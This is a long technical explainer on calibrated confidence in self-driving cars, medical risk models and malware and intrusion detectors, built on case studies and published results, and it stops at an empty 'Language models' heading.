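On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report describes in unusual detail what the car's detection system computed before the crash, so the case is a good test of what calibrated confidence could have changed.

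Uber's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). It then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time the class changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed its response by one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

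When the system classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 51 metres away and still had time to stop. At the speed it was travelling, it needed about 28 metres to stop under hard braking (7 metres per second squared). Even at 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate hard braking would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour.

Calibrated probabilities could have helped if the software had acted on all of them instead of just the top class. Suppose the system had given "vehicle" 0.4, "bicycle" 0.3 and "unknown object" 0.3. Small changes in the image would have changed the top class repeatedly, but the probability that something solid was there would have stayed close to 1. A rule that weighed the harm of a collision against the harm of a needless stop would have depended little on the exact class.

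But the system also had to predict that she would move into the car's path, and calibrating the class scores would not have restored the positions it ignored. Calibration on ordinary test data also would not have guaranteed good probabilities for people pushing bicycles across dark roads, because such cases are so rare that their errors barely affect the average. The one-second delay was mainly a problem of refinement. Uber added it because the system could not tell real emergencies from false ones well enough, and rescaling its scores would not have improved that.

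The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's assessment of risks and its supervision of operators. An earlier warning based on the system's uncertainty might have made her look up, but she might also have learned to ignore such warnings if they had come several times an hour.

### Road-vehicle standards

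The ISO 26262 standard covers hazards from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. An overconfident detector that runs as designed has no such fault, so it fits better under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that are inadequate for the situation even without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the component from the hazards of the whole vehicle and assemble evidence that the component meets them.

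Under this approach, the need for calibration depends on the car's design. If the braking rule compares a detector's confidence with a threshold, an error in that confidence can cause a collision, so the developer has good reason to limit that error. The developer should specify how much the predicted and actual bounding boxes must overlap for a detection to count as correct, and apply the limit separately to small, distant and poorly lit people. The developer also needs to limit the share of pedestrians the detector misses, because the calibration figure doesn't include them.

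## Medical diagnosis

A doctor who receives a probability of disease can usually treat the patient, order another test, refer the patient to a specialist or wait. The doctor may also tell the patient the probability, and the patient may act on it. Medical statisticians have methods for evaluating such probabilities that, unlike the ECE, also assess whether using the model would lead to better decisions.

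### From a probability to an operation

The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery. It is a regression model, not a neural network, but the same measures apply to both. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues use ADNEX as the running example in their guidance, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which a medical journal published as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

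The surgeon has to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Clinical guidance often recommends advanced surgery when the risk of malignancy is 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, and within that range the choice depends on the patient and the doctor. A calibrated probability is useful to all of these doctors because they can apply their own thresholds to it, whereas a yes-or-no answer already has a threshold built in.

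Net benefit measures how good the resulting decisions are. For a threshold $t$ and $n$ patients, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, each needless operation counts one ninth as much as a correct one. The table applies this weighting to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

| Who gets advanced surgery | Malignant tumours | Benign tumours | Net benefit |
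|---|---|---|---|
| Women with an ADNEX risk of 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the model instead of operating on everyone is equivalent to sparing about 130 of every 1,000 women a needless advanced operation, after counting each missed cancer as nine such operations.

ADNEX was poorly calibrated. It predicted about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434. On average, a predicted risk of 10% meant a real risk of about 20%. The model still had a higher net benefit than treating all patients or treating none at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so a miscalibrated model can still be useful. However, miscalibration changed the best cut-off. If a missed cancer is counted as nine times as harmful as a needless operation, total harm was lowest when operating at a predicted risk of 6%, not 10%.

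Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the probabilities with a method similar to Platt scaling. This put more women above the 10% threshold, so the model found more of the cancers but also flagged more benign tumours. Its accuracy fell even though its probabilities had improved, so a hospital that judged the correction by accuracy would have rejected it.

According to the guidance, good calibration and good ranking do not show that a model is fit to use, because neither accounts for the harm that mistakes cause. Net benefit does, but it is calculated from past records and assumes that doctors will follow the threshold. A clinical trial is needed to find out whether patients do better.

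### Calibration in the large, slope and curve

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last:

- *Mean calibration*, or calibration in the large, compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who have the disease.
- *Weak calibration* also requires Cox's slope to be 1, so that the risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate.
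- *Moderate calibration* requires the whole calibration curve to lie on the diagonal. This is the ordinary definition for a two-class model.
- *Strong calibration* requires the risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which they call utopian.

One example is a model that predicts coronary artery disease in people with chest pain. Researchers built it on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, and others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept in Innsbruck was −1.04, so the model greatly overestimated risk. If the error had been the same for everyone on the log-odds scale, a predicted risk of 50% would have corresponded to an actual risk of about 26%. The calibration slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were also too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the original data (31%), so a lower rate of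 disease cannot explain the overestimate. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration.

An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a good calibration curve, because a model's predicted risks can be too high in one range and too low in another. Estimating the curve takes more data than estimating the intercept and slope, and a suggested minimum is 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. For smaller samples, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to use only the intercept and slope.

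The newer guidance covers 32 performance measures and recommends a smoothed calibration curve with confidence intervals as the main way to check calibration. It ranks the expected calibration error (ECE) lower because the ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped and doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. It also recommends reporting AUROC, net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease.

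### When the better ranking leads to worse decisions

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate why calibration matters in medicine by comparing QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two models that predict a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. In a test on 2 million British patients, Framingham ranked people very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore mean selecting nearly twice as many men for treatment.

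A wrong probability can also do harm when nobody applies a threshold. A couple considering in vitro fertilization may use their estimated chance of a live birth to decide whether to proceed. An estimate that is much too high gives them false hope, even if the model ranks couples correctly.

Jiang, Osl and colleagues (2011), in *Calibrating predictive model estimates to support personalized medicine*, make a similar argument about risk calculators for individual patients. They imagine a model that gives a risk of 0.99 to everyone who has the disease and 0.98 to everyone who doesn't. It ranks patients perfectly, but its estimates would frighten the healthy ones. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe one patient's true risk, because every patient is unique. The best available check is the rate of disease among similar patients.

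Their correction chooses a different group of similar patients for each case. Suppose a logistic regression gives a patient a risk of 18%, with a confidence interval from 10% to 26%. The method collects all the training cases with a predicted risk in that interval and uses the share who had the disease, perhaps 12%, as the new estimate. A less certain prediction has a wider interval and so a larger comparison group. Jiang and colleagues reported better calibration than with binning, Platt scaling or isotonic regression. However, one of their main measures was the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which Van Calster and colleagues advise against. It sorts patients into arbitrary groups, has little power to detect miscalibration, and gives a p-value that does not show the size or direction of the error.

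### Referring the uncertain cases

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the eye. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran an early large test of whether a network could refer its uncertain cases to a doctor. They trained the network on 35,126 photographs and tested it on 53,576 others. They used Monte Carlo dropout to measure uncertainty by how much the network's answers varied between runs on the same photograph.

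Without referral, the network was right on about 87% of the photographs. When it passed on the 20% with the most variable answers, it was right on at least 90% of the rest. Passing on a random 20% left accuracy at 87%. AUROC also rose steadily as the network referred more cases:

| Task and photographs | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy, main test set | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
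| Moderate or worse, main test set | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Any retinopathy, separate collection | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Moderate or worse, separate collection | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The signal also worked on the separate collection of 1,200 photographs, which came from another source. In several settings, the network met the British screening programme's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity after referring at most 20% of cases.

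Referral removed only about two fifths of the network's errors. At 87% accuracy, the network misclassified roughly 7,000 photographs, and up to 4,300 of those errors remained after it referred about 10,700 photographs to doctors. The network had classified roughly three quarters of the referred photographs correctly. The study measured performance only on the photographs the network kept and did not test how well doctors would do on the rest, so it cannot show how many errors the network and doctors would make together.

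These networks are old, and Leibig and colleagues tested the quality of the ordering, not calibration. A later paper, *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, used the same dropout method and found that averaging the repeated predictions raised the overall accuracy of three networks by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. An overall gain can hide a lack of improvement on the most important disease. In DenseNet-169, the network that improved most, results for basal cell carcinoma rose by 6.1 points, but those for melanoma, which is far more often fatal, did not improve significantly.

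Work on retinopathy has since added prediction sets to these methods. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* does so because dropout and similar approximations can lower the ECE but do not guarantee how often the true grade will be among those offered. Conformal prediction provides this guarantee on average, as long as new patients resemble the calibration cases.

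### Three readers and one scan

Every measure so far assumes that the right answer is known. In medicine, that answer is often a doctor's opinion, and doctors disagree. The usual practice is to ask several doctors and keep the majority label.

Suppose three radiologists read each of 100 similar scans, and each time two call the scan malignant and one calls it benign. A network's logits for the two classes differ by 2 on every scan, which gives a confidence of 0.88 in "malignant". The network looks underconfident when judged against the majority labels, because it matches all 100, but it is overconfident when judged against a randomly chosen radiologist, because it is then right 67% of the time. Temperature scaling on the majority labels would push the temperature towards zero and the confidence towards 1. Fitting to the individual opinions would give a temperature of 2.9 and a confidence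 of 0.67.

Asking more doctors makes the majority label more misleading about how divided they are. If 70% of all radiologists would call a scan malignant, a panel of three has a 78% chance of a "malignant" majority, and a panel of nine has a 90% chance. The larger panel makes the label look more certain, even though 30% of radiologists would still not call the scan malignant.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, proved under simplifying assumptions that majority labels make the fitted temperature too low. They also built an artificial example with three clusters of points, in which annotators split 70 to 30 on the middle cluster. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE measured against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, so a developer who had only those labels would have seen an improvement, but it raised the ECE measured against individual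 opinions from 6.3% to 9.6%.

They then compared corrections on real networks. The table gives the ECE in percent, measured against individual opinions. About 51 people labelled each everyday photograph. The skin data covered eight conditions, with nine simulated dermatologists per image.

| Correction | Photographs, ResNet | Skin, EfficientNet | Skin, Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 25.9 | 21.3 |
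| Temperature, majority labels | 4.3 | 18.7 | 17.0 |
| Temperature, one random opinion per image | 1.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| Temperature, all opinions | 1.5 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression, all opinions | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Fitting the temperature to one random opinion per image worked almost as well as using all of them, because the temperature is a single number fitted to thousands of images, and random opinions average out to the true split. An easy way to apply this is to keep the individual readings for the calibration set, or to have each image read once by a randomly chosen doctor. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did not help, and they were often slightly worse than a single temperature.

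When only majority labels are available, Tao and colleagues suggest softening them according to the network's average uncertainty. Compared with ordinary temperature scaling, this halved the calibration error for EfficientNet, to 9.3%, but barely reduced it for the Vision Transformer, to 15.5%. The method uses the network's uncertainty as a proxy for disagreement among doctors, which it doesn't always reflect well.

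The skin results need caution because the simulated dermatologists disagreed at a rate that depended only on the type of lesion, so an obvious melanoma caused as much disagreement as a borderline one. A more basic objection is that a network calibrated to doctors' opinions predicts what a doctor would say, which may differ from what the patient has. If biopsies showed that half of the 100 scans in the example came from patients with cancer, the right confidence would be 0.5, and both sets of labels would give the wrong answer. Biopsy results or later outcomes are better calibration targets where they exist.

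### Labels that are simply wrong

Doctors also make slips, and software that extracts labels from written reports makes more. Penso studied this case and found the opposite effect: random mistakes in the labels make the fitted temperature too high. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other $k-1$ classes. If the network's true accuracy in a bin is $A$, its measured accuracy is

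$$\tilde{A} = (1-\varepsilon)A + \frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}(1-A)$$

With seven classes and 20% of the labels wrong, a network that is right 90% of the time seems to be right only 72% of the time. Ordinary temperature scaling then lowers its confidence to match. If the engineer knows $\varepsilon$, she can solve the equation for the true accuracy $A$ and fit the temperature to that instead. She doesn't need to know which labels are wrong, since only the average in each bin matters.

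Penso tested this on medical images after randomly changing 20% of the calibration labels. The table shows the calibration error of a ResNet-50 in percent, calculated with equal-mass bins.

| Images | No correction | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Scaling that allows for noise | Ordinary scaling, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
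| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

On all three datasets, ordinary temperature scaling was worse than no calibration. The corrected version came close to the result with clean labels when Penso supplied the true noise level. In a further experiment, the network estimated the noise during training, which worked on most of the datasets but failed on the full set of chest X-rays, where more than 60% of the images had no finding. With 5% of the labels wrong, the correction left an error of 12.8%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary scaling. This is a serious limitation because many medical datasets are just as unbalanced.

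How to handle disagreement among the readers of a scan depends on its cause. If three readers each mislabel 20% of clear scans by accident, their majority label is wrong on only about 10%, so voting helps. If they disagree because the scans are ambiguous, voting hides the ambiguity. One way to tell these causes apart is to show each reader some images twice, because a reader who contradicts herself is probably making accidental errors.

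### One model per expert

Disagreement can also be systematic. Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, asked two experts to mark living organoids in microscope images. Laboratories test drugs on these small clumps of tissue, which were grown from patients' bowel tumours. One expert marked about 60 organoids per image and the other about 40.

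Campi and colleagues trained ten models on each of two experts' labels and averaged the confidence scores of all 20, counting a model that found nothing at a spot as a score of zero. If all ten models trained on the first expert's labels mark an object with a confidence of 0.9 and none of the other ten mark it, the object gets 0.45. The detection calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for 20 models trained in the usual way, on a random mixture of both experts' labels. Detection accuracy was about the same.

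The final test used only 20 images, which the two experts had labelled together. Neither ensemble received a post-hoc correction, although such corrections had beaten more elaborate methods on street scenes and everyday photographs. A useful next test would be whether isotonic regression, one such correction, closes the gap, since running 20 models on every image takes 20 times as much computation as running one.

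### Patient groups

A model can be well calibrated across all of a hospital's patients but miscalibrated for some groups, if the groups' errors cancel out. The 2025 guidance recommends calibration plots for subgroups as a partial step towards strong calibration and as a check on fairness to minorities. It includes calibration plots of the ADNEX model by menopausal status.

Checking calibration within patient groups takes a lot of data. If a calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the disease, and 5% of a group have it, the group must contain at least 4,000 patients. If the group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, the hospital needs records for at least 40,000. For rare diseases and small minorities, there may be only enough data to estimate a calibration intercept and slope.

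Calibration within a group can also drift after a hospital starts using a model. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examines this for MUST-Plus, which predicts malnutrition in patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and notes that few studies have assessed models after deployment. *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins* recommends that developers of models that simulate an individual patient check calibration over time, in different places and across relevant groups.

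Scanners, laboratory kits and the people who operate them can produce similar differences. For example, Van Calster and colleagues note that ultrasound measurements of a tumour's blood supply vary between operators, and even between repeat measurements by the same operator. If one clinic systematically measures higher values than another, the same model will estimate higher risks for its patients. Roschewitz and colleagues found that changes in hospital and scanner affected image networks, and Hekler and colleagues found that good calibration on web photographs did not carry over to medical images. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on its own patients.

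### What published studies report

TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models, recommended reporting calibration even before its 2024 update for AI, TRIPOD+AI. But *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, notes that surveys of machine learning across medicine have repeatedly found that studies omit calibration more often than any other measure. Even studies that claim to have tested a model on outside patients frequently omit it.

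Omitting calibration results can hide poor probability estimates behind a high AUROC. In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, which describes calibration reporting as a TRIPOD+AI requirement, the model ranked children very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96, but its highest predicted risks were still too extreme after isotonic regression. The study attributes this to class weighting, a common technique that makes one class count for more during training. Weighting changes the probabilities as if that class were more common than it is, and AUROC cannot detect the change.

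The heart surgery review also describes better practice with the established risk scores. These scores are simpler than the new machine learning models and often rank patients less well, but their developers have worked to keep them calibrated. The American STS scores are periodically re-estimated, and many studies have examined how to recalibrate the European score, EuroSCORE II.

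## Security: malware, intrusions and deliberate attack

Unlike diseases, attackers adapt to the models used to detect them. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and change the code until no scanner flags it. Analysts can also check only a few of the files and connections a detector scores, and malicious ones are rare. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) reports that the security company Kaspersky found 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025.

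### What a 0.9 is worth in an alert queue

Suppose a company's detector scores a million events a day, each on a different computer, and 100 of them are malicious. Its top group contains 50 events, of which 45 are malicious. A second group contains 250 events, of which 30 are malicious. The other 25 malicious events are among the remaining 999,700.

A calibrated detector gives the first group a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.12. If the company automatically isolates every computer with a score of at least 0.9, it isolates 50 computers, five of them needlessly. An overconfident detector might rank the events in the same order but give the two groups 0.99 and 0.9. The same rule would isolate 300 computers, 225 of them needlessly. Those false alarms are only 0.02% of the harmless events, but they make up three quarters of the isolations because attacks are rare.

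Analysts who check the top 100 alerts by hand find about 51 attacks with either detector, because inflated scores don't change the order of the alerts. Suppose a calibrated email filter then adds 100 alerts with a score of 0.5 to the same queue. With the calibrated detector, the analysts check the detector's first group and 50 of the email alerts, and find about 70 attacks. With the overconfident detector, they still find about 51, because the detector's second group ranks above the email alerts.

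An ordinary test could easily miss this problem. The overconfident detector's ECE, computed on the probability of an attack, is only about 0.0002 if its scores for the other 999,700 events are right.

### Twenty-four Android malware detectors

*Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) combined four neural malware detectors with six calibration strategies, including no calibration. The 24 detectors were trained on Drebin, which contains 5,560 malicious and 42,333 harmless Android apps from before 2013. On held-out Drebin apps, every detector was more than 98% accurate and had an ECE of at most 0.015. Weighting every bin equally raised the error to between 0.02 and 0.26, because the ordinary ECE mostly reflects the many harmless apps.

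The table shows the ECE of one detector, DeepDrebin, in three tests. The second test used apps from another source, and the third used malware that the researchers had altered to evade detection while keeping it working.

| Strategy | Same collection | Another source | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.359 | 1.000 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.007 | 0.363 | 0.992 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.002 | 0.274 | 1.000 |
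| Variational inference | 0.012 | 0.210 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.005 | 0.394 | 1.000 |
| Weighted ensemble | 0.004 | 0.397 | 1.000 |

Variational inference raised DeepDrebin's accuracy from 64% to 83% on apps from another source. Discarding the apps with the most uncertain answers also made several detectors more accurate on the rest, but it hardly helped the uncorrected detectors, whose answers for many apps were completely certain. Part of the calibration error in this test probably comes from the change in class frequencies, since 97% of the new apps were malicious, compared with 12% in the training collection.

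Change over time was harder to handle. Li and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Ensembles helped for the first few months, but then the advantage faded. Even as their accuracy fell, most detectors remained confident about most apps.

Uncertainty estimates did not help against the stronger of two attacks. DeepDrebin and a second detector classified all 1,100 altered apps as harmless with nearly complete confidence. A third detector, DeepDroid, still caught 84% to 94% of them, depending on the strategy. However, the attack did not target the sequences of program instructions that DeepDroid uses as input, so this result does not show that it would withstand an attack designed for it.

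### Intrusions and unknown attacks

Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained several models on harmless traffic and six kinds of attack from a test network of internet-connected devices, and held back three other kinds of attack as unknowns. An ordinary neural network was right 92% of the time, a Bayesian one 97%, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) 98%.

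They then kept only the answers above a confidence threshold and raised the threshold step by step. The accuracy of the Bayesian network and the random forest rose throughout. The ordinary network's accuracy rose at first but dropped when only its most confident answers remained, because some of those were wrong.

The ordinary network's uncertainty separated unknown attacks from known traffic with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for the Bayesian network and 0.90 for the forest. Talpini and colleagues also proposed another Bayesian network, which is more uncertain far from the training data and reached 0.91. They accepted false alarm rates of up to 20%, which would mean 200,000 false alarms on a million connections a day.

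Their calibration figures are hard to interpret. They report an ECE of about 0.8 for nearly every model and call the models well calibrated because this is below 1. But ECE cannot exceed 1, so either the models were very badly calibrated or the figure measures something else. The results with a rising threshold are better evidence.

Newer studies disagree about how well calibration holds up on network traffic. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) tested a small new neural network and several standard methods on five days of recorded traffic. When the days were mixed before the data was split into training and test sets, the methods separated attacks from harmless traffic almost perfectly, with an ECE of at most 0.001. When the test traffic came from a later day, calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.40 for every method. The methods could still partly rank attacks above harmless traffic, with an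 AUROC of 0.73 for the new network and 0.64 for XGBoost, the best-known competitor. The later day included a family of attacks absent from the training data, so correcting for changed class frequencies could not have restored calibration.

Santillana also proved that combining two perfectly calibrated outputs can produce a calibration error of 0.25. For example, suppose two outputs each give the same event a probability of 0.5. A program that multiplies them as if they were independent gets 0.25, although the event happens half the time.

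*Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) reports a better result than Santillana's. Its detector updates the probability of an incident as traffic arrives and compares it with a cost-based threshold. On two standard traffic datasets, its probabilities stayed close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Continuous updating may explain part of the difference between the two results. The detector has not yet run on a company's live traffic.

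Prediction sets are another option. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes a detector that abstains when no class meets its calibrated threshold. The experiments altered the calibration and test traffic at random in the same way, so they do not show how the method would perform against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

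### Passing drifting samples to analysts

Malware detectors often send the files that look least like their training data to an analyst. Transcendent, a method from 2022, uses conformal prediction to select these files. As Herzog and colleagues describe it, the method gives each answer a credibility score, which measures how typical the file is of its predicted class. If a new file labelled "malware" looks stranger than 970 of 1,000 known malicious files, its credibility is about 0.03. Transcendent uses labelled data to set a threshold for each class and rejects answers that score below it.

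Herzog and colleagues tested four versions of Transcendent and ten other classifiers, with 16 confidence scores in all, on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each classifier received 400 new labels a month, mostly for the apps it was least certain about. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. The best classifier averaged an F1 of 43.5%, and every classifier lost 0.8 to 1.6 points a month.

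The confidence scores were a weak guide to errors. Each month, the 400 apps with the least confident predictions accounted for at most 31% of the errors, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. By the last six months, one score did worse than chance at separating errors from correct answers, and a correction that keeps the order of the scores cannot fix this.

Withholding the uncertain answers lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the 16 scores. This happens when many of the withheld answers are correct detections. Suppose a detector finds 40 malicious apps, misses 60 and raises 40 false alarms, for an F1 of 44%. If it withholds 20 of the correct detections, 10 of the misses and 10 of the false alarms, F1 falls to 33%. An analyst who examines the withheld apps may still catch the malware, but F1 on the remaining apps does not include those detections.

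The four versions of Transcendent gained the most from withholding answers, between 6 and 7 points. But their F1 declined about as fast as that of their underlying classifiers, and their ability to rank errors declined faster. The analysts' workload was also hard to control. The researchers reset each threshold every month to send analysts about 12% of apps, but the actual share ranged from 9% to 24%, depending on the score.

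The steady decline may not be universal. On three older collections of apps, detection mostly stayed level or improved for the five methods tested. The researchers consider the newer collection more realistic, partly because only about one in ten of its apps is malicious.

### Attacks on confidence itself

Someone who can alter a network's inputs can make its confidence misleading without changing the predicted class. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on image classifiers in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. The table shows the calibration error in percent, using equal-mass bins, before any attack and under the most damaging of four attacks. Adversarial training means training the network on altered inputs with their correct labels.

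| Images | Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 3.7 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 9.0 | 13.5 |

An operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice these attacks, because they don't change the network's answers. Adversarial training made calibration less sensitive to attack but worse on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary network was under attack.

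### Low confidence as a training target

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) proposed training a network to have low confidence on altered inputs, so that a threshold can reject them. As *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) explains, the training target moves from the true label towards equal probabilities as the alteration grows. With $K$ classes, the targets are

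$$\text{true class: } \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \text{every other class: } \frac{1-\lambda}{K}$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for an unaltered image and 0 once the alteration reaches a set size. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.55 for the true class and 0.05 for each of the others.

The method used only one kind of alteration in training but improved robustness to larger alterations and to other kinds. The tests included seven attacks adapted to produce high confidence. However, *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that training sets the probability of the true class, while a deployed network reports the probability of its top class. These probabilities differ whenever the answer is wrong, so the confidence of wrong answers may not follow the training target.

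### Certified bounds

Tests with known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one. Emde and colleagues therefore calculate how bad calibration could become under any change to the input up to a given size. They start from a classifier that averages its answers over many noisy copies of each input. Existing theory guarantees that, within a certain distance of the input, the classifier's answer stays the same and its confidence stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$.

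The worst possible Brier score for the top answer follows directly. Every correct answer takes its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest:

$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\right]$$

Suppose a model gives four correct answers with confidence 0.9, which an attacker can lower to 0.8, and one wrong answer with confidence 0.6, which the attacker can raise to 0.75. The attacker can then raise the Brier score from 0.08 to at most 0.14.

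The worst ECE is harder to find because changing a confidence can move it to another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, but the search may miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

Training networks on inputs altered to damage calibration lowered the estimated worst-case error on CIFAR-10 from 10.9% to 10.0% for the smallest changes considered and from 56% to 47% for the largest. On ImageNet the improvement was only 1% to 2%. An error of 47% is still far too large for a system that acts on confidence. The bounds also suit images better than malware, because an attacker who rewrites a program must keep it working but need not keep the change small.

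### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

A different kind of guarantee places no limit on how the data change. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, showed how to keep a stream of forecasts calibrated even when an opponent chooses the inputs and outcomes. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The original model gives a probability for a new case.
2. The method finds the bin that contains this probability. Each bin has its own small forecasting program, which knows only the earlier outcomes in that bin.
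3. That program issues the corrected probability.
4. The true outcome becomes known, and the program updates itself.

This resembles histogram binning, except that the correction in each bin keeps changing as outcomes arrive. The small programs must use some randomness, because an opponent who could predict every forecast exactly could always arrange the opposite outcome.

Kuleshov and Ermon proved that the calibration error of the corrected forecasts falls below any chosen level in the long run. These forecasts also do almost as well as the originals on any bounded proper scoring rule that meets mild conditions. The part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of outcomes, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes.

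The guarantee covers only calibration, so the forecasts can still be uninformative. In one experiment, the opponent made the outcome negative whenever the forecast was above 0.5 and positive otherwise. The method soon produced calibrated forecasts that were, in the researchers' words, "not very accurate".

The method also needs the true outcome after every forecast, which security teams rarely have. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that true labels for malware typically arrive after a significant delay. If labels take 30 days, a detector that scores a million events a day issues 30 million forecasts before the first outcome arrives. An attacker can change techniques several times in that period.

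Most events never receive a reliable label. Analysts mainly examine files that a detector has flagged or scored with low confidence, so malware that it classifies as harmless with high confidence is rarely labelled. The recalibrated probability for files classified as harmless can therefore stay wrong for as long as the attack goes unnoticed.

### What calibration can do against an opponent

When attacks resemble recent, labelled ones, calibrated confidence can help operators decide which responses to automate and how many analysts they need, and merge alerts from several detectors. They have to refit the calibration often and test it on data collected after the data used to fit it, since a random split of old data can hide nearly all of the calibration error.

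An analyst cannot rely on a detector's confidence score to reveal a file that someone has altered to look harmless, because the alteration also changes the score. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can miss malicious files. If it gives each of 10,000 files a 99% probability of being harmless, about 100 of them are malicious, and an attacker needs only one to succeed.

High confidence that a file is harmless therefore needs support from a check the attacker has not targeted. A second detector that reads different features can provide this, as DeepDroid did in the 2021 tests. The operator can also limit what a program may access even after the detector has passed it. High confidence that a file is malicious also calls for some caution, since an attacker may trigger false alarms to exhaust the analysts or make the company disconnect its own computers.

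## Language models

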